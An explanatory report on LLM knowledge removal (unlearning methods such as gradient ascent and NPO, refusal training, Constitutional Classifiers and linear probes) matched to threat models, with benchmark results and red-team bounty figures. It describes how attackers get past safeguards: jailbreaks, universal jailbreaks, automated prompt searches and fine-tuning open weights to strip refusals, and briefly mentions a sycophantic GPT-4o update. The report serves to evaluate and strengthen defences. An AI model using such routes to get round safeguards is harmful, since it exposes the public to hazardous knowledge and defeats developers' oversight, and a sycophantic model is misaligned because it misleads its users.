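# Matching knowledge-removal methods to the threat models they are meant to address

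## Four ways to remove knowledge and the attackers they face

In work on large language models, knowledge removal means keeping a model from revealing dangerous or private information it learned in training, such as specialist knowledge of pathogens or a stranger's home address. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, whether or not it knows the answer. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can also use filters to screen the questions going in and the answers coming out. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it acts as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Pretraining data filtering removes material on a topic from the training text before training starts. Some developers also train the model further, which is meant to make a safeguard survive later changes to the model.

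Each method works against only some attackers. A filter may stop someone who types questions into a website, but a person who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter. Any claim that a method works therefore depends on a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access, data, skill and money they have, and what they want. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to start by stating what a safeguard must prevent, and to name the threat actors and the assumptions behind that claim.

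### How a model holds knowledge

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The weights start out random. At each point in a passage, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Pretraining, the first and longest phase, repeats this over trillions of tokens. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase, according to studies cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). They learn facts by learning to predict text, without anyone entering the facts one by one. For example, if sentences about Paris appear often in the training text, training pushes the weights to carry the fact that Paris is in France, because this improves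 the model's predictions.

A fact stored like this has no single location that an engineer could find and erase. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as spread across many parameters and entangled with other knowledge, so that removing one item can damage unrelated ones. Models also memorise some passages outright, including rare and sensitive ones, though much of their knowledge is generalised from many texts. In one experiment in *SoK*, a survey (or "systematisation of knowledge") on unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), unlearning worked equally well when the researchers altered randomly selected regions of the model, which suggests that location may matter little.

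A model can know an answer and still refuse to give it, because developers shape its behavior after it has acquired its knowledge. They do this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an example. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. Before its release in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues gave it a test that required long written answers on sensitive biology (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It scored 0.0 because it refused to comply. The same team then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do well at biology with a web browser, and that copy exceeded the human expert baseline on the same test. Part of the improvement came from new ability and part from the end of the refusals, so the original score did not show that the model lacked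 the knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting Jain and colleagues (2023), who say that fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them.

Conversely, a model can give an answer that isn't stored in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models lacked this knowledge but could still use it when it was in the prompt, as it would be if a search tool had retrieved a textbook chapter.

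### Four aims

Suppose a model's training text included several locksmiths' manuals and a forum post in which a woman gave her address and said she keeps a spare key under a flowerpot. A developer might want four different things.

The narrowest way is to erase a particular fact. The model should no longer be able to say where this woman's key is, but everything else it knows about keys, flowerpots and her street should stay the same. The post is the forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the data on which the model should stay unchanged. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, by Xu, Du and colleagues, gives the standard formal definition. If D is all the training data, D_f is the forget set, and A is the training procedure, then the original model is M = A(D). The ideal result is the model trained without the post, M_r = A(D \ D_f). Retraining a large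 model for every request costs far too much, so an unlearning algorithm U starts from M and produces a substitute, M_f = U(M, D_f). The closer M_f is to M_r, the better the algorithm has done. Exact unlearning requires the two to be statistically indistinguishable. Approximate unlearning requires only that they be close, and is nearly all that anyone attempts on large models.

Suppressing a capability is a wider aim. The developer wants the model to be of no use to someone trying to open a lock without its key. Deleting lockpicking manuals from the training data would not achieve this, because hardware catalogues, physics textbooks and crime novels carry some of the same knowledge. A model may rebuild a capability by recombining harmless knowledge it has kept, which Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider the main limit on unlearning as a safety measure in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning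 for AI Safety*. They see removing specific, identifiable records as the more promising use. Suppression also denies help to a householder who has locked herself out, not just to a burglar. It is usually measured with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a public multiple-choice test that stands in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover proxy knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge close to a dangerous topic, so a low score is only indirect evidence about the dangerous knowledge.

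A developer may instead settle for refusal, where the model retains the knowledge but declines to share it. Unlike erasing the knowledge, refusal can depend on the request. The same model may explain to an apprentice locksmith how a pin tumbler lock works and decline to help someone open a neighbour's door. But because the model still contains the knowledge, anything that removes the refusal makes that knowledge accessible again.

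The last aim, resisting recovery, is for any of these safeguards to survive further training. Suppose someone downloads the model that has lost its skill with locks and fine-tunes it on twenty pages of a manual. If the whole skill comes back, including techniques those pages never mention, then it was still in the model in some form. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune a safeguarded model and measure how fast the removed knowledge returns. Tamper resistance is the amount of modification to the weights that a safeguard survives. It is always a matter of degree, because someone with the complete manuals can teach the skill to a model that never had it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only aim to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

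### Writing down an attacker

A description of an attacker starts with their goal, which needs careful definition. In *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still fluent and capable. If the model agrees to everything but produces nonsense, the attack has failed, although a crude test of refusals would record it as a success. The next five entries in the description cover the attacker's means.

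- Access: whether they can only send prompts, can also submit data for fine-tuning, or hold the weights. It matters too whether they can get an earlier copy of the model, from before the safeguard went in.
- Data: what relevant text they have or can collect, and whether it overlaps with the forget set.
- Computing budget: how much training they can pay for. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.
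- Skill: both in machine learning and in the subject. An expert in the subject can write training examples and recognise a wrong answer, which a novice cannot do.
- Outside information: what they can learn without the model, from books, search engines, colleagues or other models, and what they can feed into it.

Wallace and colleagues specify most of these for their worst case. Their attacker holds the weights of gpt-oss, can collect data in the harmful domain, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the expertise to run it, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The model has a web browser, so it can use outside information during both training and testing. They also set an upper limit by assuming that this attacker cannot build a model of the same quality from scratch. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) writes a similar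 limit as an inequality, C_attack ≪ min{C_pretrain, C_distill}, which means that the attacker's budget is far smaller than both the cost of pretraining a model and the cost of reconstructing a comparable unprotected one. Any threat model for released weights should include some such limit, because an organisation that can train its own model has no need to attack someone else's.

The attacker in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) also downloads the weights and has a small part of the forget set to fine-tune on, but has only the computing resources of a realistic user of a commercial model and cannot obtain the model as it was before unlearning. Both attackers are "white-box", a coarse term meaning that they can see inside the model. A safeguard that stops this attacker may still fail against one with a million dollars. It offers no protection if the developer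 has already published the original model, since the attacker can download that instead.

Outside information is the part of the threat model that connects a test of the model to harm in the world. If an attacker already has the manuals, a model that recites them adds little. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they would have had. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk, as Wallace and colleagues quote it, depends on "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors". Measuring that directly requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

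### The standard cases

Most published threat models are versions of three attackers, to whom the law adds a fourth figure who attacks nobody.

An attacker who can only send prompts faces a hosted model, which users reach through the developer's service without access to its weights. These attackers vary widely in skill. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes a "very weak" adversary, who asks ordinary questions in various formats and uses no optimisation or tricks of wording, and reports that unlearning methods struggle even against this adversary. The most skilled attackers run automated searches for prompts that get past a safeguard. Shankar and colleagues judge that hiding the knowledge is enough against casual questioning but not against a determined search of this kind.

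A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can do more. They upload examples, the provider trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer uses the copy through the provider's servers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) describes a threat model in which the customer controls only the uploaded data, while the provider picks the training algorithm and its settings. Huang and colleagues think customers more often include harmful examples by accident than on purpose, and they cite findings that even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Some services now give customers more control. *One Year of Tinker* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes one in which customers bring their own training code, loss function and rewards, and the company supplies the infrastructure. For such a service, the skill and data entries must account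 for a customer who designs the training as well as the dataset.

Anyone with open weights can retrain the model, edit it, or read its internal activity without being monitored. This group includes both the hobbyist who removes refusals for amusement and the funded team that Wallace and colleagues imagine. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

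The fourth figure is a claimant, the woman with the flowerpot in the running example. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the deletion of personal data when, for instance, the data are no longer necessary or they have withdrawn their consent. She wants the model to stop containing her record, and she wants someone to show her that it has. Barez and colleagues note that deleting the forum post from the developer's database does not achieve this, because the model may have memorised it. They also see a mismatch between the law, which treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, and the available checks, which yield only probabilities. The threat model for her case describes the budget and skill of whoever might try to extract the record, rather than her own. That attacker could be a stranger sending prompts, or someone using membership inference,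 a family of statistical tests for whether a given text was in the training data.

### Who moves last

The order in which the two sides act separates the fine-tuning service from open weights more sharply than anything the attacker knows or owns.

In a fine-tuning service, the provider safeguards the model before the customer submits data and acts again afterwards. Microsoft automatically checks uploaded training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Screening the data alone would miss datasets whose harm is only implicit. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore gave an auditing agent the dataset and the model before and after fine-tuning, and had it assign the job a risk score. They report that the agent can detect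 harmful fine-tuning before deployment, in an evaluation built on eight strong attacks. The provider can also act after deployment. OpenAI's *Safety checks* covers all fine-tuned versions of its models and describes blocking individual users for suspicious biology or chemistry activity, though it warns business customers that a blocked user may open another account.

Because the provider has the last move, it could in principle repeat its whole safety training after every customer's job. Huang and colleagues explain that providers generally do not, because the cost recurs with each request and the extra training can spoil the task the customer paid for. The provider also keeps this advantage only while the model stays on its servers. If it hands over the finished weights, the customer has the same access as anyone else who holds a model's weights.

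Zloczower and colleagues point out that when a model's weights are open, the defender acts only once, before release, while the attacker controls every later update and decides when to stop. Training the safeguard for longer doesn't remove this advantage, because the attacker chooses how much to train after the defender has committed to a fixed amount. A safeguard that holds only up to the amount of training its designers tried will fail against an attacker who doubles it.

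*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before release, during a customer's fine-tuning, or after that fine-tuning, and notes that the last two kinds assume a provider controls the model. For open weights, only what the developer did before release remains. The developer also cannot recall the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has more than three million downloads a month and could not be withdrawn in the same way.

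### Removal and suppression

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by their designers' intent. Removal-intended methods aim to eliminate the knowledge, or the trace of the training data, from the model. Suppression-intended methods may leave it encoded in the model but restrict the output so that the model behaves as if it were gone. In the running example, removal would leave nothing in the weights that connects the woman's address with a flowerpot, while suppression would leave that connection in place and train the model to answer "I don't know" or to name a doormat.

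The word "unlearning" covers both removing knowledge and concealing it because the usual definition is based on outputs. Ren and colleagues write p* for the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set, and define the task as finding a distribution p_u as close to p* as possible. This definition doesn't refer to the weights, so a model that has lost a fact and one that conceals it can score the same on the prompts a tester happens to try. It also admits methods that leave the model unchanged and only add an instruction to the user's prompt. Another reason is that the term came from data protection, where the goal was deletion, and researchers later applied it to copyright and hazardous knowledge, where keeping the information out of the model's outputs might be enough.

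A method intended to remove knowledge may not remove it. The most common such method is gradient ascent, which reverses the training step on the forget set to make the target text less likely. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a model's internal activity on three groups of questions about invented authors: those it had unlearned, those it was supposed to retain, and those it had never seen. If the knowledge had been removed, activity on the unlearned questions should have resembled activity on the unseen ones. Instead, it formed a separate cluster, far from both other groups. Placing an unlearned question next to an ordinary one also made the model worse at answering the ordinary one. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the unlearned material and responds as if it lacked the knowledge. The evidence comes from a small synthetic dataset, but it is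 consistent with how easily later fine-tuning restores supposedly unlearned knowledge.

The surveys seem to disagree about whether suppression is good enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand true removal, while controlling the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues rank the needs almost the other way round. They describe three increasingly strict levels: behavioural suppression; attenuation, in which the internal trace is weaker but still there; and true forgetting, in which the model is equivalent to one trained without the data. They hold that memorised personal data require at least attenuation and that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting.

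Most of the conflict disappears once the attacker is specified. Ren and colleagues describe a model that no longer reproduces the material "under expected usage conditions", and the operator of a hosted model has some control over those conditions. Shankar and colleagues assume that someone who wants hazardous knowledge may hold the weights, in which case any kind of use has to be expected.

Shankar and colleagues find no gradient-based unlearning method that achieves true forgetting. Pretraining data filtering instead trains the reference model M_r directly, although the filter can miss documents and the model may work out some of the removed knowledge from the remaining text.

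## Erasing particular facts or records

Some removal requests concern a specific item, such as a home address, the text of a novel or an article that accuses the wrong man of a crime. The item came from particular documents, so removal has a definite goal, which is to produce the model that would have resulted from training without them.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training has random elements, such as the order of the documents, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. Exact unlearning, as defined earlier, therefore compares probabilities: the unlearned model, U(A(D), D_f), must have the same distribution as the retrained one, A(D \ D_f). Approximate unlearning only needs the two distributions to be close, and a common way to write this uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

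P[U(A(D), D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D \ D_f) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning.

This kind of condition comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much any single record can affect a result. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *TOFU* that the condition is hard to verify once a model exists. Guarantees are also rare for language models. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) describe procedures for exact removal that take less computation than full retraining, but developers must adopt them before training starts. The proofs for approximate methods mostly concern classifiers. Researchers therefore use a weaker check. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues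 (2024) want the unlearned and retrained models to score about the same on any measure, though in practice they can only try a few.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Take the question "Where does she keep her spare key?" as x and the answer in the forum post as y. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer. Ordinary training lowers −log π_θ(y|x), which makes the answer likelier. Gradient ascent flips the sign and minimises

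L_GA(θ) = E[log π_θ(y|x)],

where E is the average over the forget set. The program takes a batch of forget-set examples, computes this loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

This loss has no lower limit. When the answer's probability falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the loss goes from −4.6 to −13.8. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simple classifier that each step keeps moving the weights by about as much as before, even after the classifier has stopped predicting the answer. In a language model, the same weights also carry grammar and everything else the model knows, so the whole model deteriorates until it produces gibberish. The paper calls this catastrophic collapse. On its smallest forgetting task, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth step, and results then declined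 drastically. A developer could try to stop in time, but the right moment varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps only the rejected ones, which here are the answers in the forget set. Its loss is

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)],

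where π_ref is a frozen copy of the original model and β is a positive setting. As the answer becomes unlikely, the ratio approaches zero and so does the loss, which cannot go lower. The gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by a weight:

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β).

At the start the two models agree and W is 1. With β = 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues used, W drops to about 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than before. Halving the probability of each token in a 33-token answer reduces the answer's probability by nearly that much. Examples therefore affect the model's weights less as the model unlearns them. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but logarithmically under NPO.

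Although NPO causes slower drift than gradient ascent, on its own it also reduced the score on retained material to zero in Lee and colleagues' tests. Developers usually add a retain term, which is ordinary training on the retain set alongside the unlearning. With a retain term, NPO was the only method Zhang and colleagues tried that could make a model convincingly forget 10% of the TOFU authors and stay mostly useful. The model answered questions about the forgotten authors with fluent, wrong sentences.

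### Testing against a retrained model

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. No other text mentions these authors, so the questions and answers are the model's only source on them. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a model on all 200, then apply a method meant to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they fine-tune the same base model on only the remaining authors.

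The truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, with each probability adjusted for length. If the right answer gives a novelist's genre as historical fiction, a wrong one might say romance. A low ratio means the model still assigns more probability to the right answer, even if it no longer states it. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned and retrained models. Its p-value is the "forget quality", and a value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the models. A separate utility score covers the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

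None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05, even for two authors. Reaching it would also be weaker evidence than it sounds, because a high p-value only means that the test found no difference. Differences are harder to find with the 40 questions about two authors than with the 400 about twenty.

MUSE uses real text (BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books) and has six criteria. A data owner wants the model not to reproduce the removed passages, answer questions about them, or reveal that it trained on them. A developer wants the rest of the model to keep working, including after large removal requests and after many in a row. Most of the scores measure word overlap with the true text, from 0 to 100. The privacy score comes from a membership inference test and is zero for the retrained model. A strongly negative score means the removed passages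 still look familiar to the model. A strongly positive score means they look less familiar than text it has never seen, which also reveals that it once trained on them.

Lee and colleagues' results for the news articles show how much the comparison with a retrained model matters.

| Model | Reproduces removed articles | Answers about removed articles | Answers about retained articles | Privacy score (%) |
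|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| NPO, also trained on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| NPO, held close to the original on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |

The retrained model never saw the removed articles and still scores 20.8 and 33.1, because a sensible guess shares some words with the truth. Unlearning should therefore aim for these scores rather than zero. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) measures success on MUSE by the straight-line distance from the retrained model, with the original model's distance set at 100%. On the first three columns, the original is √(37.6² + 30.8² + 0.2²) = 48.6 points away. Gradient ascent is √(20.8² + 33.1² + 55.0²) = 67.5 points away, or 139%, which is further than the original model that has unlearned nothing. The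 last version of NPO is closest, at 19.5 points or 40%, but its privacy score is almost as bad as the original's, so a membership test could still show that the articles had been in the training data.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do much better than the first ones, but many of the published scores no longer measure closeness to a retrained model. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the word "unlearning", criticises later studies that use TOFU without the retrained reference and count any failure to reproduce an answer as forgetting, a test that suppression can pass. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) does report the reference. After forgetting 20 authors, its model has a combined score of 0.80, against 0.68 for the retrained model. The combined score rises as recall falls, so scoring above the retrained model means the method has overshot. On average,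 the *BLADE* model gives the forgotten answers a probability of 0.009, compared with 0.116 for the retrained model. This might suit a publisher worried about copying, but it might not suit someone who wants no sign that her record was ever in the model.

Rankings of methods are also unstable. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials each. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, came first, largely because it stopped near the retrained model's level of forgetting (0.32 against 0.31, where higher means more forgotten). Gradient ascent with a retain term reached 0.97 and scored almost zero on privacy. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests, however, SimNPO produced almost no forgetting, and the model still assigned a probability of 0.84 to the answers it was meant to forget. Different tuning may explain the gap. Dorna and colleagues' own ranking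 also changed considerably when they combined the scores in another way.

A service that takes deletion requests must handle them one after another, and a method that does well on the first request may do badly on later ones. On the MUSE news articles, the best combined score after one request was 0.58, but the same method's score fell to 0.02 after the second. BLADE started slightly lower but stayed above 0.52 through four requests.

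Both benchmarks plant the knowledge by fine-tuning at the end of training, so retraining a reference model without it takes little compute. In most real cases, however, the model learned the record during pretraining. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) includes a test closer to those cases, using a 2.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had pretrained on text containing planted noise. A statistical test shows whether a model was trained on the noise, so checking whether the model has forgotten it doesn't require retraining a second model.

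### Removing data and controlling outputs

Suppose the developer retrains the model without the forum post, so it has no record of the woman. When someone asks where she keeps her spare key, the model still answers correctly that the key is probably under a flowerpot, because many people keep one there.

Bogen and colleagues' main argument is that even after data is removed from a model's training set, the model can produce content that resembles it, because models generalise. For example, a model trained without a woman's health records has still learned from many people like her, and a user who supplies her address and demographic details may get a correct inference about her condition. They also discuss CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Those images include personal photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, taken at places such as Disney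 World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey.

A developer could respond by removing more data, but it isn't clear where to stop. Bogen and colleagues suggest that keeping Spiderman out of a model's pictures might require removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. Suppressing the output, by contrast, leaves the data in the model, and a filter that blocks the woman's address may even need a copy of it.

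One reply is that a duty to delete may not cover outputs. Bogen and colleagues accept this for some requests. If the complaint is that a developer used someone's data without consent, retraining without the data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about that person from data that others agreed to share. On this view, the lucky guess about the flowerpot does not violate the duty to delete.

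The reply is sound for a duty of that kind, but it mainly helps developers who retrain or use an exact method. Gradient ascent and NPO do not guarantee that the record's influence has gone, and Bogen and colleagues think that methods without such a guarantee would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly requires removal. The developer must also decide what counts as the person's data. A request to delete someone's photographs might or might not cover family pictures, or a stranger's picture with her in the background.

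Lawyers and researchers still debate whether and how Article 17 applies to trained models, and some rules concern outputs more than storage. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to remove certain search results from its European versions, but not necessarily delete the underlying data. California's privacy regulators treat inferences as personal information when a business uses them to profile someone. For the man in the false article, the output matters most. If other websites repeat the accusation, a model that has unlearned the article can still produce it.

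### Why a capability is harder

Maini and colleagues expect most removal requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents, and they designed TOFU to reflect this. A capability such as lockpicking does not come from only a few documents. Bogen and colleagues give the example that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules.

Without a definite forget set, there is also no retrained model to compare with. For knowledge from a model's general training, *Forget What Comes Next* sets the target at random-guess accuracy, 25%, but a model can also reach that score by suppressing knowledge it still has.

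Erasure works less well when the targeted facts overlap with knowledge worth keeping. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured the similarity in wording between the forget and retain sets as 0.957 for the MUSE news articles and 0.391 for the books, out of a maximum of 1. Six of the eight methods they tested did worse on the news. They suspect overlap is the cause, though the retrained model also scored lower there. They have not tested their method on removing a whole domain, such as unsafe biology, and warn that the overlap there may be more than it can handle.

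## Protecting a hosted model with refusals and classifiers

A developer who cannot cleanly erase a capability can leave it in the model and control who uses it. This works only for a hosted model, where an attacker who can only send prompts must get past the developer's safeguards to get an answer.

### Refusal training

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on requests it should decline, paired with refusals, and on ordinary requests, paired with helpful answers, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. For a harmful request x and a refusal r, training lowers the usual loss, −log π_θ(r|x). Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. OpenAI's version, Deliberative Alignment, trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it replies.

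This loss has no term that rewards removing knowledge from the model. Once the refusal has a probability of 0.999, the loss is about 0.001, and more training on that request barely changes the weights.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have shown that refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model. Using jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards, they obtained forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

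### Classifiers around the model

Because refusals can fail, some developers add classifiers, separate AI systems that read a conversation and estimate whether it is harmful. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic conversations based on a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and block. In the first version, an input classifier read the user's prompt and an output classifier scored the reply as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

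*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two versions of Anthropic's system. Anthropic invited people to find a universal jailbreak for the prototype, meaning a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a field. According to a summary on NeuronFeed, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An updated version blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, by NeuronFeed's account, though these were synthetic prompts, not attempts by people adapting to the defence. It raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic reports that participants in a later bug bounty, which paid outsiders to break the system,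 found one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, retested the older design and then changed it in three steps. First, they replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. A four-digit number, for example, looks harmless on its own but not as a reply to a question about a neighbour's burglar alarm. This change increased the compute needed to run the classifiers by 50%.

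The second step reduced the compute required with a cascade. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can be oversensitive.

In the third step, a linear probe took over the first stage. The probe is a short formula applied to the protected model's own internal activity. At token t it computes

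z_t = Wᵀψ_t + b,

where ψ_t is a list of numbers describing the activity in the model's layers, and W and b are learned in training. A standard function then turns z_t into a probability of harm. During training the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The model has already computed ψ_t in order to write its reply, which makes the probe almost free. In Cunningham and colleagues' example it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they miss fewer attacks than either does alone.

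On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, attacks succeeded against the probe alone about 1.4% of the time. Those attackers had never faced the probe, so the team also had people attack each complete system. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that produced harmful answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

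| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Added computing (older design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, retested | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

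Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

If the older design adds 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, the final one adds less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain, because it rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and bounty rules changed over time. The results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it did, with substantial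 effort and automated tools.

The drop in refusals also looks smaller than reported. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their retested copy of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

Getting past the classifiers doesn't always give an attacker the model's full ability. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the attacks on the older design with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less, and AISI's near-complete answers suggest that some already have.

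### How long expert testers need

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first model, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, which required a new attack. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

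One team took those seven hours to find a successful attack, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' 1,736 hours are the total for everyone who tried. AISI's figure also applies to biology, which developers defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that December, Davies (2025) put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Extra classifiers often cover only one subject, and a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block.

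Newer results are mixed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described how Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it said that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on its cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI had made progress towards one in a short first test.

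For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, and Grok 4.5 had them in every field tested, at a cost of $58. These figures are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. With expert help, the number of universal jailbreaks found for some models rose about tenfold.

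These figures all describe finding a jailbreak rather than using one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop one. But a novice who is given a finished jailbreak can skip that work, so the protection also depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks new attacks. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaking Fable 5 slow and resource-intensive enough that it can catch jailbreaks before anyone uses them at scale.

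### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

At launch, Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing them. This happened when its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Users were told about the switch, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

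Routing makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic could therefore make its classifiers much broader. Its earlier ones blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, while Fable 5's covered most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it made the change because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and because its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

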